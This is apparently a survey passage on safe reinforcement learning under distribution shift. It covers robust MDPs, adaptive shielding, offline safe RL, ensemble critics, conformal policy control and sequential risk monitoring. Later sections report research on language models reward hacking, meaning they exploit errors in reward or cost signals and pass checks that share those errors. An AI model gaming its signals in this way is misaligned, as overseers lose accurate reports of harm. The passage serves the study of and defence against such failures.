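*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ as all transition probabilities plausible given the data. If braking could be anywhere from 4 to 6 metres per second squared, a robust policy assumes it is 4. The guarantee holds only if the real dynamics belong to $\mathcal{U}$, so the guarantee doesn't cover ice, where braking drops to 2 and the car needs 100 metres to stop.

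A larger set $\mathcal{U}$ covers more shifts but permits fewer policies, so choosing it is another way of choosing a margin. Common versions choose the worst case separately for each state and action. This simplifies the calculation, but it can combine conditions that never occur together, such as ice at one step and dry asphalt at the next.

The worst case for reward can also differ from the worst case for cost, which makes the problem harder to solve. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) allows general uncertainty sets but assumes the agent can compute the worst-case value. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) considers long-run average cost over a set of dynamics around a nominal model.

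Some researchers consider planning for the worst case too restrictive. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) mentions an alternative that treats the model parameters as random and uses a chance constraint. The probability in this constraint is over possible environments, not over episodes, so a policy that is safe in 95% of plausible environments may go over budget in every episode of the other 5%.

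### Adapting while the policy runs

An agent that can identify the current dynamics doesn't have to prepare for all possible dynamics. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, consider robots that aren't given the values of mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity, which can change between episodes. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed neural-network functions. The robot recomputes the weights from its recent movements with a small least-squares calculation, without retraining.

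A shield then checks the policy's proposals by sampling several actions, predicting where each would lead, and subtracting a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. The robot picks one of the best actions that still count as safe after the subtraction. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

Suppose the prediction error exceeds its bound at a share $q$ of steps, and the shield finds no safe action at a share $\epsilon$ of the remaining steps. The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to $q+\epsilon(1-q)$. The experiments used $q=2\%$, which allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000 even if a safe action is always available. With $\epsilon=5\%$, the limit rises to about 69 steps in 1,000. Nobody knows $\epsilon$ beforehand, and the theorem also assumes that the error bound stays calibrated as conditions change.

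Kwon and colleagues trained policies with physical parameters from 0.3 to 1.7, then tested them with added obstacles and parameters drawn from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shielded policies kept violations low and still earned good rewards, while two of the standard methods kept costs low only by giving up much of their reward. This is strong evidence for the adaptation because the standard methods, unlike the shielded policies, received the true parameters. Episodes took about 5% to 45% longer to run.

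These results all come from simulation, with three training runs per method. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence if the data used to train the model cover extreme dynamics poorly. The robot also has to move under the new dynamics before it can recognise them, and its first movements may be dangerous.

### Learning from a fixed log

A policy's own actions can cause a shift between training and deployment. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions and cannot try anything out. Once it acts differently from the log, it enters situations where it has little or no data.

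The usual theory limits this with a coverage assumption. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes that the best policy visits no state-action pair more than $C^*$ times as often as it appears in the log, and that the agent knows $C^*$. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.1% of the log, $C^*$ is at least 100.

Pessimism reduces how much the logged data must cover. An algorithm that relies on point estimates needs good data on every policy it might choose, since a poorly covered policy may have the best estimate by chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any single policy that the data covers well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Wei calls full coverage impractical and describes a method that safely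 improves on a reference policy using data with only partial coverage. For costs, the argument requires an upper bound that exceeds the true cost where data is sparse. Visit counts provide such a bound in small environments, but a neural critic may not.

Another option is to keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, bound the extra cost of a policy whose KL divergence from the logged one is at most $D$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost of at most 1 per step and $D=0.01$, the bound on the extra discounted cost is more than 1,400, although the largest possible total is 100. Reducing the bound to 1 would require $D$ to be about $5\times10^{-9}$. Staying close to the logged behaviour also doesn't ensure safety if that behaviour was already over budget.

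Another problem is that logs from dangerous settings may contain few or no unsafe steps, because people stop the robot before anything goes wrong. A cost critic trained on such a log can learn to predict zero cost everywhere. The log may even show a robot heading for an obstacle too fast to stop, with the recording cut off just before the crash. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible.

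The PROCO method gets the missing information from a written description of the danger. A language model turns the description into a cost function that is stricter than the real one. PROCO checks this function against the log and up to 100 unsafe steps, so it does use some unsafe examples. A set of dynamics models learned from the log then simulates short continuations, and the critic uses the most dangerous prediction.

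PROCO was tested on 17 simulated tasks after the unsafe data was removed from the logs. A method with ordinary conservative cost estimates had the highest average cost, 12.6 times the limit, and met the limit on only three tasks. The table shows three other offline methods with and without PROCO and gives costs as multiples of the limit.

| Method | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Tasks within the limit |
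|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0, then 15 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 1, then 12 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 2, then 8 |

Adding PROCO makes the methods much safer but also greatly reduces their reward. However, the methods without PROCO exceeded the cost limit while earning their higher reward. The stated aim was zero cost, but an average cost of up to 10 per episode counted as safe.

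The main theorem assumes that every infeasible state leads to an unsafe one within a fixed number of steps, and that the true next state is always among the models' predictions. The second assumption is hard to justify for models trained only on safe behaviour. In the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are difficult to learn, longer simulated rollouts made the policies less safe.

### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

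Several of these methods use disagreement between models as a warning, which often works. *UNIQ* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement is low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, but notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, treats disagreement as a sign of scarce data rather than a complete test for anomalies.

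The way an ensemble's critics are trained can undermine the warning their disagreement gives. Many algorithms train all the critics towards one shared pessimistic target. In *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum proved that this can produce optimistic estimates in reward critics, for which pessimism means a low estimate. When a network learns a lower value at one point, its prediction at another may rise. With a shared target, these side effects act on the uncertainty penalty at every update and can turn it into a bonus. If each critic has its own target, the algorithm subtracts the critics' standard deviation only at the end, which can't raise the estimate because a standard deviation is never negative.

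In a toy problem with 25 data points, at least one penalty turned into a bonus in 221 of 1,000 runs. Shared targets also failed completely on a set of maze tasks. With separate targets, the same kind of ensemble scored 73 and 71 on the two versions of the largest maze, while the best earlier method scored 40 and 48.

Training each ensemble member on its own targets doesn't make up for gaps in the log, such as a lack of accidents. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles could need an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions when the log was similarly narrow, for example when it contained only expert behaviour.

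### Limiting how far a new policy may move

An agent cannot know how the world will change, but it can calculate how its own choices will. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to move from a safe policy $\pi_0$ towards a better but untested policy $\pi_1$. They cap the new policy's probabilities relative to the old ones:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

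Raising $\beta$ moves the policy from nearly the safe policy to nearly the new one. To choose $\beta$, the method reweights the outcomes recorded under the safe policy. If the new policy is three times as likely as the safe policy to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts three times. The method adds an allowance for the next, unseen outcome and raises $\beta$ until any further increase would push the estimated risk past the limit. For a policy that takes one action per prompt, $w$ is then largely a design choice. Over many steps, the ratios multiply as before.

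The guarantee covers the average risk over both the recorded data and the next action, plus a term for how much $\beta$ depends on any single data point. It requires prompts that don't change and exact weights. Exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of biomolecular design. Without the cap, the share of proposals that broke the constraint soon rose above 80%. The cap controlled this share, and with limits above 60% the search also found slightly better sequences because it wasted fewer attempts. Safety applications would need a limit far below 60%.

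A threshold calibrated under one policy is also not valid for the next, because the new policy produces different trajectories. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) corrects the threshold with a bound on how much the safety score can change between the two policies. This requires knowing the bound.

### A cost signal that misses the harm

The bounds at the start of this section apply to recorded cost, so they can hold with $d=0$ while people are still hurt by harms that go unrecorded. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, its cost signal detects 90% of those, and training removes all the detected ones. About 1% of answers are still harmful, but the recorded rate is zero, and the model will pass a held-out test that uses the same signal, however many prompts the test includes.

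*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward signal. Some forms of reward hacking persisted because every member of the ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

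A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation matters. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, or 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

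Disagreement among cost critics cannot reveal an error they all share. If five critics all predict a cost of 20 and the true cost is 30, their outputs are the same as if the true cost were 20. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove more generally that an ensemble's scores cannot identify a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions.

They also tested whether penalising disagreement between the judges helps in practice. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The best-scoring answer was correct 10.0% of the time with a plain average and 10.8% with the penalty, a difference well within chance. Averaging five judges worked better than using a single judge, mainly because the winning answer's score overstated its quality less.

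Pessimism in earlier training may not help either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively offline can show more reward hacking when they later continue to learn online.

Outside evidence therefore has to come from a different kind of source, such as human labels, accident reports or an exact check of the result. Another learned judge may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

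### Testing again after release

A deployed policy's episodes show whether the risk has changed. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) takes the average cost of $n$ new deployments, subtracts an allowance for chance based on Hoeffding's inequality, and compares the result with the upper bound from training. If the result is higher, conditions have probably become worse. Distinguishing a violation rate of 6% from a limit of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 600 episodes, about 36 of which will have gone over budget.

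A sequential test can react much sooner. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the risk is within its limit. For a limit of 1%, the monitor could start with a total of one unit of money, then multiply the total by 6 after each violation and by about 0.95 after each safe episode. As long as the true risk is at most 1%, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the risk rises to 6% when monitoring begins, the total reaches 20 after roughly 60 episodes, including three or four violations.

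The monitor requires no estimate of $d$ or $w$ and no explanation of what has changed. But someone has to recognise and record each violation soon after it happens, and episodes have to be frequent. A delivery fleet might complete 60 episodes in an hour, while the lutein process, with its six-day batches, would take almost a year to complete as many.
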